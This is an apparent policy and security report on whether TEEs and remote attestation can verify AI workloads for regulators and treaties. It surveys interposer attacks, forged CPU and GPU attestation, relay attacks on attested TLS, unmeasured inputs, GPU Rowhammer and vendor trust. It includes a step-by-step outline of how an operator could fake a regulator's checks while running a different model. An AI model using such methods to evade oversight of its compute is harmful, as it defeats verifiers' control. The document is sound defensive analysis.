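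The AMD result is narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running in a confidential virtual machine, but they don't report extracting the processor's own attestation key. The attack works because AMD's newest processors hide a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from a device on the bus. Stealing a workload's signing key can still be enough to defeat verification. If a server uses that key to sign records of which model answered a prompt, the thief can sign false records while the CPU's attestation report remains genuine.

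### Borrowing somebody else's GPU

A forged CPU attestation report also undermines the GPU's attestation. Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software in TDX virtual machines. They took an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. Two applications, a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection.

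This works because the GPU's report doesn't identify the virtual machine that uses the GPU. The defence described earlier, in which measured software in the virtual machine itself requests the GPU's report, fails here because only the CPU's report shows that this software is running.

In the earlier example of a regulator checking which model answered a test prompt, an operator with a stolen Intel key could cheat as follows:

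1. It signs a CPU report containing the measurement of the agreed image, while running different software.
2. It passes the regulator's nonce to a genuine GPU and returns that GPU's report.
3. It runs whatever model it likes, then signs the answer together with the hash of the declared model.

The regulator's checks would all pass. If the cloud provider is cheating, it also gets the AI company's weights, because the company sends the decryption key to what looks like a TEE.

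NVIDIA could stop the borrowing by including the virtual machine's identity in the GPU's report. Even then, an operator with real GPUs of its own could connect one to a fake TEE, use it for forbidden training, and still get a passing report, because the GPU's report covers neither the driver nor the workload.

### How far one stolen key goes

Each Intel server has its own key, so stealing one doesn't reveal what is in another server's memory. But many verifiers only check that a report comes from some genuine, up-to-date Intel processor, so an attacker with one stolen key can forge reports for any number of servers that don't exist.

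To limit this, a verifier can keep a list of the individual processors it accepts. The 10,000-GPU cluster considered earlier has 1,250 hosts, so an operator who wanted to fake all of them would need 1,250 keys. At 15 minutes each, that would take one team

1,250 × 15 minutes ≈ 312 hours

or 13 days of continuous work, plus the time to open the servers and put them back. A state could easily afford that. However, an operator that only wants to hide what a few servers are doing needs only a few keys.

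When servers share a secret, breaking into one can also expose the others' data. Secret Network, a blockchain project, kept the same master key in every participating server's TEE. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one server's TEE and used it to obtain the master key, which gave access to the whole network's private data. An AI company that sends the same key for decrypting model weights to hundreds of servers takes a similar risk.

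If a theft is discovered, the vendor can put the stolen key's certificate on a revocation list, and verifiers will then reject reports that depend on it. But a passive interposer leaves no trace in the reports, so the vendor may never find out. The operator could also attack the same server again after it gets a new key, because the flaw is in the hardware. The vendor could revoke every affected processor, but that would exclude most of the Intel servers that run confidential GPUs.

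Updates normally repair firmware flaws by giving the patched processor a new key, which the verifier can require. This fails if the attacker obtains the secret from which the processor derives its keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how researchers extracted that secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. Anyone who has the secret can also derive the key for a patched version, so a report that the firmware is up to date is no longer strong evidence that it is, and the verifier would have to stop accepting the chip.

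### Is the GPU's own memory encrypted?

Sources disagree about this partly because NVIDIA sells different kinds of GPU under the same generation name. Its large data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the GPU. Some smaller cards have separate memory chips on the circuit board.

| GPU | Where the memory is | Encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper H100 | In the package | No |
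| Blackwell B200 and B300 | In the package | Apparently not |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | On the board | Yes, according to NVIDIA |
| Rubin | In the package | Not publicly documented |

According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to its external memory. The B200 entry includes no such statement, and Tinfoil (2026), the company where Verma and Drean work, says explicitly that HBM is not encrypted. So Blackwell's workstation-class card encrypts its memory, but the Blackwell chips that train frontier models probably don't.

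NVIDIA's product page for Rubin says that confidential computing "protects" GPU memory, which could mean encryption or only access rules like the H100's. VentureBeat's report that Rubin encrypts every bus doesn't settle which, since it seems to be about links between chips. A verifier should assume that the data in Rubin's memory are readable until NVIDIA says otherwise.

Reading an H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be much harder than reading a CPU's memory module. Its 5,120 data lines are all sealed inside the package, with no socket where an attacker could insert a device. The attacker would have to open the package without breaking the connections, then probe wires far finer than those on a circuit board while the chip is running. This would require a chip-analysis laboratory and would probably destroy some GPUs. A state with thousands of GPUs could accept those losses, and it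 would not need to decrypt any data it reached.

Probing the memory wouldn't be enough to get the GPU's fused signing key, which NVIDIA says Blackwell GPUs never expose to software, firmware or the host. An attacker would have to extract it from the processor chip itself, which is probably harder. Few attackers would have reason to try, because they could get a CPU key for under $1,000.

The RTX PRO 6000's encryption may not be an improvement. The card's memory is on the board, where a probe can reach it more easily, and NVIDIA doesn't say whether the encryption is deterministic.

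### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD accept that the attacks work but don't consider them product failures. Intel (2025) says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no integrity or replay protection, and that it stated these limits in 2021. It therefore didn't plan to register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

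Even if the vendors changed their minds, they couldn't do much for processors already in use. Intel has indicated to Chuang and colleagues that no update can alter the encryption engine. Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, for extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM that redirect memory addresses. Nothing in Intel's description suggests that this mode would stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic.

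A partial workaround is to store a changing counter next to each piece of sensitive data, so that equal data no longer look the same when encrypted. One version adds a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data, which doubles the memory needed. That could be acceptable for a small signing program, but hardly for a model's weights. The workaround also doesn't detect when an attacker puts old data back. A lasting fix would require new processors with redesigned memory encryption.

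Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat that TEEs are supposed to address. He has a point, since the Confidential Computing Consortium also says that a TEE should withstand simple physical attacks such as monitoring the bus. NVIDIA goes further than the CPU makers, as Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, including interposers on PCIe and DDR memory that leak data or code. But NVIDIA leaves the protection of the CPU's memory to Intel and AMD, who exclude such attacks. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's document could easily believe, wrongly, that the CPU's memory is protected against them.

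The vendors' position that physical access is out of scope is defensible for a cloud customer who already trusts the provider to guard its buildings. It is much weaker in an audit, where the company being checked may own the building. It fails for a treaty, because the operator who has physical access is the party the verifier suspects.

### Proving where the machine is

If TEEs are only safe in a well-guarded building, the verifier needs to know that the machine is in one. An ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the processor is. The Ritual review notes that Google published the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, but that its TDX reports carried no Google signature. Someone could run that firmware on a TDX server in a basement, and the report would look like one from Google's data centre.

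Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, in *Mind the Gap*, use the name "proof of cloud" for cryptographic evidence that a machine belongs to a known provider's data centre. Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsement, works like this:

1. When the provider installs a server, the server generates an identity, which a factory reset can later replace.
2. The provider signs a statement that this identity is part of its inventory.
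3. The processor includes the identity in each attestation report.
4. The verifier accepts a report only if the identity matches a statement from a provider it trusts.

A thief who extracts a key from a server at home then gains nothing, because no trusted provider has endorsed that server.

Another design, from *Proof of Cloud* (2025), adds evidence from a separate security chip that the infrastructure owner vouches for. The verifier compares measurements from the two chips and times their replies, since a long delay may mean the machine is forwarding questions to a machine elsewhere. Unlike Intel's design, this one also checks the hypervisor, but it is harder to deploy.

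At the time of the Ritual review, Intel had published its specification but not the tools to use it, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. Microsoft's Azure already signed evidence that a virtual machine was running in its cloud. Some blockchain projects relied on people visiting data centres to confirm which processors were there. These visits are slow but don't require the provider to sign anything.

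All these schemes depend on the provider's honesty. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a provider could take an endorsed server out of the building, and the server would keep producing valid evidence until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. A provider that wanted to cheat could also install an interposer without moving the server.

Proof of location is a good defence against physical attacks for cloud customers. To attack a server in a large provider's data centre, someone has to bring in equipment, get past guards and access controls, and open a machine that is in use. Several people may notice, and any of them could report it. Customers should ask for the proof, because without it the server could be in a basement where an attacker can work on it unnoticed.

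In an audit, the value of the proof depends on who signs it. If an AI company rents its servers from an independent cloud provider, the provider can vouch for machines that the company's staff can't touch. A company that runs its own data centres would be vouching for itself. A regulator could require an outside firm to keep the inventory and control access to the servers, but both sides would then have to trust that firm.

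Under a treaty, knowing where the servers are may offer no reassurance, because the prover's government controls the guards and technicians. The verifier's own inspectors would have to endorse the servers. During a visit, they could reset each Intel server's identity and sign the new one, which would make any previously stolen keys useless. But the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, so the operator could extract the new keys soon after the inspectors left. The inspectors would therefore need to keep the operator away from the memory slots between visits, for example with sealed enclosures and cameras.

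## Can it be defeated without touching the hardware?

Yes, researchers have found weaknesses at almost every layer of the system. Updates can fix most of them, unlike the flaws that interposers exploit. But the operator has to install the updates, and in an audit or under a treaty the operator is the party under suspicion.

| Layer | Main weakness | Who could exploit it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
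| GPU and driver | Readable details around encrypted commands | The host | New drivers and firmware |
| CPU | Firmware bugs, and leaks through timing | The host | Firmware updates and more careful programming |
| GPU memory | Stored bits that flip | A program running on the GPU | Stronger error correction, better memory chips |
| Connection | Attestation reports that aren't tied to the session | Someone with a server's stolen temporary key | Attestation after the connection is set up |
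| Software image | Inputs that the measurement doesn't cover | The host, or whoever built the image | Measure the inputs or reject them |

### What the host can see of the GPU

Gu and colleagues identified six paths that data take between a confidential virtual machine and an H100, and examined what a hostile host could read or change on each.

| Path | What it carries | What they found |
|---|---|---|
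| Commands to the GSP, which manages the GPU | Management commands and replies | Encrypted contents, readable headers that the host can alter |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small pieces of data | Timing reveals the rough size |
| Memory faults | Error reports | The host can see when a fault occurs |
| Unified memory | Data moving between CPU and GPU memory | Exposed queue during set-up, encrypted commands afterwards |
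| Memory wiping | Orders to erase freed memory | Readable orders, and a completion signal that the host can alter |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts and GPU programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The headers on the first path are easy to find. They are in shared memory, along with a table of addresses whose first entry is the table's own address. The host can search memory page by page for one that begins with its own address. It can then follow the table's addresses to the queues, where the headers can reveal the type of command inside.

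The host could also change the pointers in these headers so that the GPU skips commands, repeats them or handles them in the wrong order. Gu and colleagues describe this as a threat but don't report trying it. The message counters that protect against replay should make a repeated command fail to decrypt, though the host could still disrupt the work.

The timing signal is modest. Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 transfers through the GSP over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The driver could hide the difference by making every transfer take the same time or by adding random delays.

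In the scan of the GPU's control registers described earlier, the number of non-zero fields fell by 99.7%, to 1,042, when confidential mode was on. The share of fields that read as zero in that mode, 99.78%, overstates the firewall's effect because about 80% of fields returned only errors even with the mode off. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show whether the host can write to the remaining non-zero fields.

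Gu and colleagues found leaks around the encrypted data and some possible ways to interfere, but they did not read any weights or prompts, recover a session key, or make the GPU run a forged command. They could not assess the CUDA path, and their results don't cover Blackwell or encrypted NVLink.

### Attacks on the CPU from the hypervisor

The CPU has a longer record of successful attacks. Gu and colleagues cite eight works on flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four on flaws in Intel's TDX, all published between 2022 and 2026. Most of these attacks need only software.

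Some attacks exploit the hypervisor's control over when a virtual machine runs. In TDXdown, an attack on TDX, the hypervisor interrupts the virtual machine after each instruction and counts the instructions. Suppose a signing program executes 14 instructions for each 1 in the key and 10 for each 0. The hypervisor can then use the counts to recover the key one digit at a time. A program can prevent this by executing the same instructions whatever the key is.

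CounterSEVeillance gets similar information from the performance counters of AMD processors, the kind of counters that Gloria Z suggests an auditor could use.

Other attacks exploit bugs in the firmware that isolates the virtual machines. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month review of version 1.5 of Intel's TDX module, which Google and Intel carried out in 2025. The review covered major features added since version 1.0, including live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server.

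Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* reports that a review of TDX found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. Google's researchers, quoted in CRN's news report *Intel*, said the worst flaw would have let an untrusted operator "completely compromise the security guarantees of TDX". Intel has fixed all five, according to SecurityWeek.

Intel (2026) lists one of the five as a race condition that software in the hypervisor could exploit. In a typical race condition, the firmware checks a value in shared memory, the attacker changes the value, and the firmware then uses the new value. Firmware can prevent this by copying the value into private memory before checking it.

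AMD also had a serious flaw, known as Fabricked. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, a malicious hypervisor could alter start-up settings and the routing of device traffic, compromising the secrecy and integrity of confidential virtual machines.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row rapidly enough, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. An attacker can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to flip bits in someone else's rows with permission to access only their own. To prevent this, modern chips monitor for unusually heavy use of a row and recharge the rows next to it.

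In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) got around this defence on four NVIDIA workstation cards. They found that the extra recharging happens only about once every 72 regular refresh intervals. They heavily accessed the rows next to their target at other times, and used decoy rows when the chip was likely to be checking. On an A6000 card, this produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 758 for the best earlier attack.

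After the first Rowhammer attack on its GPUs in 2025, NVIDIA urged customers to turn on error correction, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Error correction stores extra bits from which the hardware can repair damaged data. In a toy version, it stores every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000:

| Copies that flip | Stored value | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | Restores 0 |
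| 2 | 0011 | Detects an error but cannot repair it |
| 3 | 0111 | "Restores" 1, which is wrong, and raises no alarm |

NVIDIA's error-correcting code adds far less extra data, one byte for every 16 bytes, but Lin and colleagues observed the same three outcomes. With error correction on, their attack on the A6000 caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair, and one that it got wrong without reporting it.

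A detected error shuts down every program on the GPU, but programs kept running for about 10 milliseconds first, long enough for the attack to use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues corrupted an entry in a page table, which determines what memory a program can reach, and from there took control of the host computer. The preparation took four days and the attack less than two minutes. With a detected error, the attack worked only if the host had turned off the IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach, but with the silent error it worked even if the IOMMU was on.

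The four vulnerable cards (A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) belong to the Ampere generation, which does not support confidential computing. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the other cards they tried, of which only the A30 had high-bandwidth memory. They did not test the H100 or any Blackwell GPU.

The Hacker News reported in 2025 that the H100 was safe because its memory chips have their own error correction. Lin and colleagues warn that this kind of correction hides errors and can still fail when several bits flip at once. So there is no evidence that GPUThor works on a GPU with a TEE, but little evidence to rule out a stronger version that does.

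In confidential mode, the attack would have to come from inside the virtual machine, since only software running there can run programs on the GPU. Under an agreement on AI, the prover might supply its own training code to run alongside the verifier's monitoring software. If that code could flip bits, it might disable the monitor. The attestation report would still look normal because it describes the software as it was at launch.

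### Connecting to the wrong machine

A client usually reaches a TEE over an encrypted TLS connection. In attested TLS, the server also sends an attestation report, and the client has to be sure that the report comes from the machine at the other end of the connection. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection during the handshake, the exchange that sets up the connection.

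Four of the methods put a single item in the report: the random number that TLS clients always send, a separate nonce for attestation, a value derived early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combine these items. Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. None of the seven methods prevented a relay attack, which could go like this:

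1. The attacker steals the temporary private key that a genuine TEE uses for its connections.
2. A client tries to contact the TEE, but the attacker answers from another machine.
3. The attacker forwards the client's nonce to the TEE, which returns a fresh report containing the nonce and its public key.
4. The attacker passes on the report and completes the handshake with the stolen key. The client's checks all pass, and it encrypts its data to the attacker.

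Stealing the key in step 1 is the hard part, because the TEE is supposed to protect it. A software bug could expose the key, or an attacker could guess it if it is predictable. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could return poorly randomised numbers while signalling success.

The remedy is to attest after the handshake, when the two ends share a secret that is unique to their session:

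during the handshake: report covers H( nonce ‖ public key )

after the handshake: report covers H( nonce ‖ value derived from the session secret )

The genuine TEE takes no part in the attacker's session with the client, so its report would contain the wrong value.

Press coverage such as SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) mixes up relay attacks with diversion attacks, which Sardar and other colleagues analysed in a separate paper. In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the connection to a compromised machine, and the client doesn't notice because attestation identifies the software rather than the particular server. In an audit, the company might exploit the same gap to send all of a regulator's test connections to one compliant server. To detect this, the regulator would need a list of the servers and a way to identify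 each one.

Severity scores are a poor guide to which weakness a verifier should worry about most. Sardar and colleagues consider attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because the relay flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The CPU flaws in their comparison score between 2.5 and 5.9. But WireTap and TEE.fail, which attack the memory bus and let an attacker forge reports, have no score.

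Some companies have responded. In September 2026, Privasys switched to attesting after the handshake. *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic of Cocos AI, describes a new design that ties the report to the session as well as the key. But Cocos AI also published two further flaws in August, both scored 9.1. One allowed reports to pass even when the field that ties them to a connection was empty. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service vulnerable.

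### What the measurement leaves out

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, that the security firm found in Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp before launch. In several cases, an attacker could have changed what the system did without changing its measurement.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a way to defeat attestation without touching the hardware. The system took its measurement before loading configuration files, which could set environment variables, the settings that programs read when they start. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load extra code into a program. An insider at Meta could have used it to add code that copied every message to a secret server, and the attestation would still have passed. Meta now blocks dangerous variables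 and allows only a limited set of characters.

Another gap involved ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables to a virtual machine. A malicious hypervisor could have added a fake device to the tables, and the operating system would have given that device access to protected memory. Meta fixed this with a bootloader that checks the tables, so that tampering now changes the measurement.

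Trail of Bits concludes that developers should either measure every input or treat it as hostile. It attributes the 28 flaws it found to the implementation rather than to the idea of a TEE. Meta fully fixed 16 of them, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed, explaining why.

Gloria Z thinks incomplete measurement may be the most likely way for this kind of verification to fail. Meta's gaps were presumably mistakes, but a company under audit could leave one on purpose and call it a mistake if anyone noticed. A regulator should therefore test the software with malicious inputs as well as read its code. Trail of Bits says such tests could have caught many of the issues in Meta's system.

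One of Meta's fixes also shows how hard it is to get the details right. Its reports originally contained nothing from the client to show that they were fresh, so an attacker who broke into a TEE once could have reused its report and keys indefinitely. Meta added the random number from the client's TLS handshake. This stops attackers from reusing old reports, but it is also one of the seven methods that Sardar and colleagues found open to relay attacks. They list Meta's later design under another of the seven, which combines a nonce with the server's public key.

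### How a patch reaches the verifier

A verifier can reject reports from processors with outdated firmware, but compromised firmware can fake the version stated in AMD's attestation report. WhatsApp's software originally accepted that stated version. It now checks the version in a certificate signed by AMD.

Attestation can only reveal flaws that the verifier knows about. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor first and keep quiet while it prepares a fix. Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA published its notice 114 days later, on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. For the relay flaw in Cocos AI's software, 143 days passed between the first private warning and the public announcement. During such a period, a system with a serious flaw can still pass as fully up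 to date.

A cloud operator wants to fix flaws quickly. Google Cloud told customers in its bulletin on Fabricked that it had already protected their virtual machines and that they didn't need to do anything. A prover that wanted to cheat would have an incentive to leave the flaw unfixed, and might have found it before anyone else did.

Gloria Z argues that verifiers should treat older versions as insecure as soon as a patch exists. That is the safe rule, but hard to apply to the 10,000-GPU cluster considered earlier, which takes 25 days to update. The verifier could reduce the risk by agreeing on an update deadline in advance and having the most sensitive work run only on patched servers.

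Attestation can also fail without an attack. NVIDIA repaired some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels. This changed the GPUs' measurements, which could make attestation fail with some driver versions.

### Are so many bugs a bad sign?

Gloria Z says that finding many vulnerabilities doesn't necessarily mean the approach is broken, because all complex systems have bugs and researchers need time to find them in closed hardware. On this view, a long list of patched flaws is to be expected as the technology matures.

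The history of TDX gives this some support. SecurityWeek reported that a review by Google and Intel before TDX went into production confirmed ten vulnerabilities, one with a severity score of 9.3. The 2025 review found five. However, the two reviews used different methods and covered different code, and the second still found a flaw that defeated TDX completely.

Comparing vendors' vulnerability counts doesn't help much. Intel (2026) says AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware than Intel did from 2023 to 2025. AMD's firmware may have more bugs, or AMD may look harder for them and disclose more. Intel also has an interest in the comparison.

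It would be more useful to know how many flaws remain. If two teams review the same system independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate:

total flaws ≈ (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

According to heise online's *Writing Help*, two audits of WhatsApp's system listed 49 vulnerabilities, 21 from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits. That total doesn't show how many appeared in both audits, a number that could be used to estimate how many flaws exist, including those neither audit found. If 14 appeared in both, the estimate would be 21 × 28 / 14 = 42 flaws, of which the auditors had found 35. If only seven did, the estimate would be 84, of which they had found half. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Verifiers could commission overlapping reviews to make such estimates.

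A fix that removes a whole class of bugs is also more useful than one that removes a single bug. Attestation after the handshake should end relay attacks of the kind that Sardar and colleagues found. Blocking LD_PRELOAD closes only that gap, and any other unmeasured inputs would still have to be found and blocked.

AI has made it easier to search for flaws. In the 2025 review of TDX, Google's team used Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM alongside manual review and its own tools, and much stronger models have appeared since. If vendors and independent researchers use these models before attackers do, they could find and fix many old bugs within a few years. That would strengthen the case that the technology is maturing, especially for code that outsiders can read. NVIDIA's closed firmware would benefit less because fewer people can check it.

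In the meantime, verifiers would have to handle many more patches. If a patch for a serious flaw arrived every 30 days and each took 25 days to install across the example cluster, some servers would be unpatched 83% of the time. A state could also use the same AI tools in secret to find flaws, test them on its own machines, and not report them.

Frequent patches are mostly good for a cloud customer because they protect the data the customer sends afterward, but a treaty verifier also relies on old records. If a flaw discovered in 2028 had existed since 2026, patching it would not show whether the prover had exploited it during those two years. To recheck that period, the verifier would need evidence that didn't depend on the flawed TEE, such as stored samples of the work to rerun on other machines.

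## Who must be trusted for an attestation to mean anything?

A chip vendor could forge an attestation report without an interposer or a firmware bug by issuing a certificate for a key it had generated itself. The forged report would pass every check. Anyone who accepts an attestation therefore trusts the companies responsible for the keys, the firmware and the chip. Most cloud customers can accept that, but it is harder to accept under a treaty, because those companies answer to one of the governments involved.

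### The companies behind one GPU report

The regulator in the earlier example checks the GPU's certificates and 64 measurements. Both are only as reliable as five pieces of work that other people did beforehand.

| Task | Who does it for an H100 | What a dishonest or coerced party could make a verifier believe |
|---|---|---|
| Making the device key and fusing it into the chip | NVIDIA, during manufacture | That a GPU signed a report, when someone with a copy of its key did |
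| Issuing and revoking certificates | NVIDIA | That a key made on a laptop belongs to a GPU, or that a stolen key is still good |
| Signing firmware | NVIDIA | That firmware with a back door is an ordinary release |
| Publishing reference values | NVIDIA | That the hash of altered firmware is an approved one |
| Designing and making the chip | NVIDIA designs it, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan | That the protections work, when a hidden circuit bypasses them |

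Copied keys are harder to detect than invented ones. A verifier that keeps its own list of inspected GPUs can reject an invented key, but a copied key would pass this check because it belongs to a real GPU on the list. NVIDIA says it destroys its copies, but outsiders can't confirm that.

Altered firmware has a different hash, so whoever signs it also needs to get the new hash into the reference files. NVIDIA can do both, because it signs and hosts those files. Baker and colleagues point out that firmware at the start of the chain reports on itself, so changes to it might go undetected. An inspector may have to open the chip and scan the memory that stores the code to find them.

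NVIDIA spreads the certificate authority for its systems' switch trays over several sites, with a root authority, an intermediate authority at headquarters, and issuing authorities for each manufacturing facility (NVIDIA, 2026). An insider at one of those facilities might be able to certify a device that doesn't exist.

Intel or AMD must be trusted in the same way for the CPU, whose report covers the AI software. A government that coerced Intel could forge these reports, as TEE.fail did with a home-made device, but for any number of servers and without opening them. Users of Intel's checking service must still trust NVIDIA, because Intel relies on NVIDIA to check the GPU's report.

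A vendor could also cause a false alarm by revoking the certificates of uncompromised GPUs, which could make an honest operator appear to be cheating.

In a domestic audit, the AI company usually has no power over the vendor, so the vendor's certificates are reasonable evidence. Google would be an exception if it used its own TPUs, since it designed those chips.

### Why neither government can accept the other's vendor

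The US government could press NVIDIA or Intel to forge attestation reports about a data centre in Texas, and the Chinese government could press Huawei to forge them about a data centre in China. American chips in a Chinese data centre avoid this problem, because the Chinese government can't order their vendors to certify a false key. But the Chinese operator would then have its model weights on chips from companies that the US government can pressure. Huawei's chips would remove that worry, but Huawei may not have put its TEE design into any product yet.

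China's suspicion of American chips is already public. In July 2025 its cyberspace regulator summoned NVIDIA over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no back doors. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature.

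Events since then have probably not reassured Beijing. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks on advanced AI chips. A trade association that includes NVIDIA called this "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could do it (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and a location check is very different from a back door. Still, a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Congress might order changes to the chips and that NVIDIA could make them.

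Even routine attestation gives information to NVIDIA, an American company, which states that its attestation service collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU.

TSMC must also be trusted, because it makes NVIDIA's GPUs in Taiwan. It can't certify a GPU that doesn't exist, because it doesn't run NVIDIA's certificate authority, but it could alter a circuit, or copy device keys if it handled them. Neither Beijing nor Washington would see TSMC as neutral. Beijing could suspect a Taiwanese company of helping Washington, and Washington could worry about Chinese agents inside TSMC.

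### How well do vendors test their security?

Even an honest vendor can make a chip with weak security. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most makers of high-performance chips seemed to neglect important security practices, though some of the evidence is now out of date.

Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading research labs to attack their products. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it disclosed for 2024. Google and Intel have since spent five months reviewing TDX together, which is the kind of test the academics wanted. NVIDIA credits several outside researchers with finding vulnerabilities in its products in 2026, but that doesn't show that any outsider has had full access to the GPU's firmware. Gu and colleagues had to study the H100 without that access.

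**Bug bounties.** NVIDIA now has a programme that pays researchers for finding flaws. Barlow (2025), in *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program*, announced private bounties and an unpaid scheme for reporting flaws in any NVIDIA product. Baker and colleagues reported that NVIDIA had no paid programme, and NVIDIA still says so on an undated web page, but both statements are out of date.

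By late November 2026, NVIDIA also had a public bounty, with a top award of $15,000. It covers the CUDA Toolkit and the Container Toolkit, but doesn't list GPU firmware or confidential computing, and it excludes attacks that need physical access. The private bounties may cover firmware and confidential computing, but their scope is not public. The top public award is half the $30,000 that Baker and colleagues give as the price of an H100, and a government that wanted to forge attestation reports could easily pay more for a vulnerability.

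**Separate security modules.** Experts in six of Baker and colleagues' interviews favoured hardware security modules, parts of a chip that handle only security and are therefore simpler to protect. The H100 has two security processors, the FSP and SEC2, and some boards also have an external security chip from Microchip, another American company. Baker and colleagues' claim that NVIDIA's GPUs lacked security modules and used the broader-purpose GSP instead therefore now looks too simple. But the separation is only partial, because the GSP still negotiates the session keys while it manages the GPU.

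A separate module wouldn't settle the matter. One expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every such module they had got hold of. The iPhone is a more hopeful example. Users often broke its secure boot in the early to mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is years out of date.

### Checking the design

A verifier who doesn't trust the vendor has to check that the design is sound and that the chip in the data centre matches it.

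Open designs help with the first. OpenTitan and Caliptra are roots of trust whose designs anyone can read. Google helped start OpenTitan. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed Caliptra for use inside data-centre chips. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. The H100 uses NVIDIA's own root of trust, so open designs don't yet help a verifier with that GPU.

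An open root of trust also covers only a small part of an AI chip. Baker and colleagues warn that it could be a decoy, present on the chip but not in control of anything. The verifier would need to see how it connects to the rest of the chip, so the vendor would have to disclose more of its design.

Published firmware would let both governments look for back doors in the code. They would also need a reproducible build, which means that anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program. Each government could then compile the code itself and check that

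H(build by A) = H(build by B) = measurement in the report

Gloria Z says full reproducibility is still unusual. A common alternative is to have a trusted service such as GitHub Actions build the program and sign a record of the build. That works for many companies, but GitHub belongs to Microsoft, so a treaty would depend on one more American company.

NVIDIA's firmware is further from this goal. It is closed-source, and NVIDIA lists encrypted firmware among the security features it added with its Turing and Ampere chips. Encryption makes the code harder for both attackers and inspectors to study. A verifier can currently conclude from a matching hash only that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA released.

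### Checking that the chip matches

A laboratory can compare a chip with its design by grinding the chip down layer by layer and photographing each layer with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues divide the comparison into two steps. Inspectors first check that the physical layout matches the layout the vendor disclosed. They then check that this layout corresponds to the disclosed circuit, with nothing added.

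The industry already uses such methods to investigate failures and patent disputes. Modern AI chips are much harder to inspect this way because they have up to 100 layers and features a few nanometres across. Inspectors could save time by grinding many copies of the chip to different depths at once, or by scanning only the root of trust, though scanning less of the chip makes it easier to miss a decoy.

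The process destroys the chip, so inspectors can only take samples. If a fraction *f* of the chips are bad and inspectors pick *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Inspecting 300 GPUs from the 10,000-GPU cluster considered earlier would destroy $9 million worth of hardware, at $30,000 per GPU. If 1% of the cluster's GPUs are bad, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of picking at least one bad GPU. If only 0.1% are bad, the chance falls to about 26%. A back door in the design itself would be in every chip, so inspecting a single chip would be enough if the inspectors could recognise the back door.

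Even a perfect inspection of a chip cannot show whether the vendor kept a copy of its signing key. Anyone with a copy could sign attestations that appear to come from the chip.

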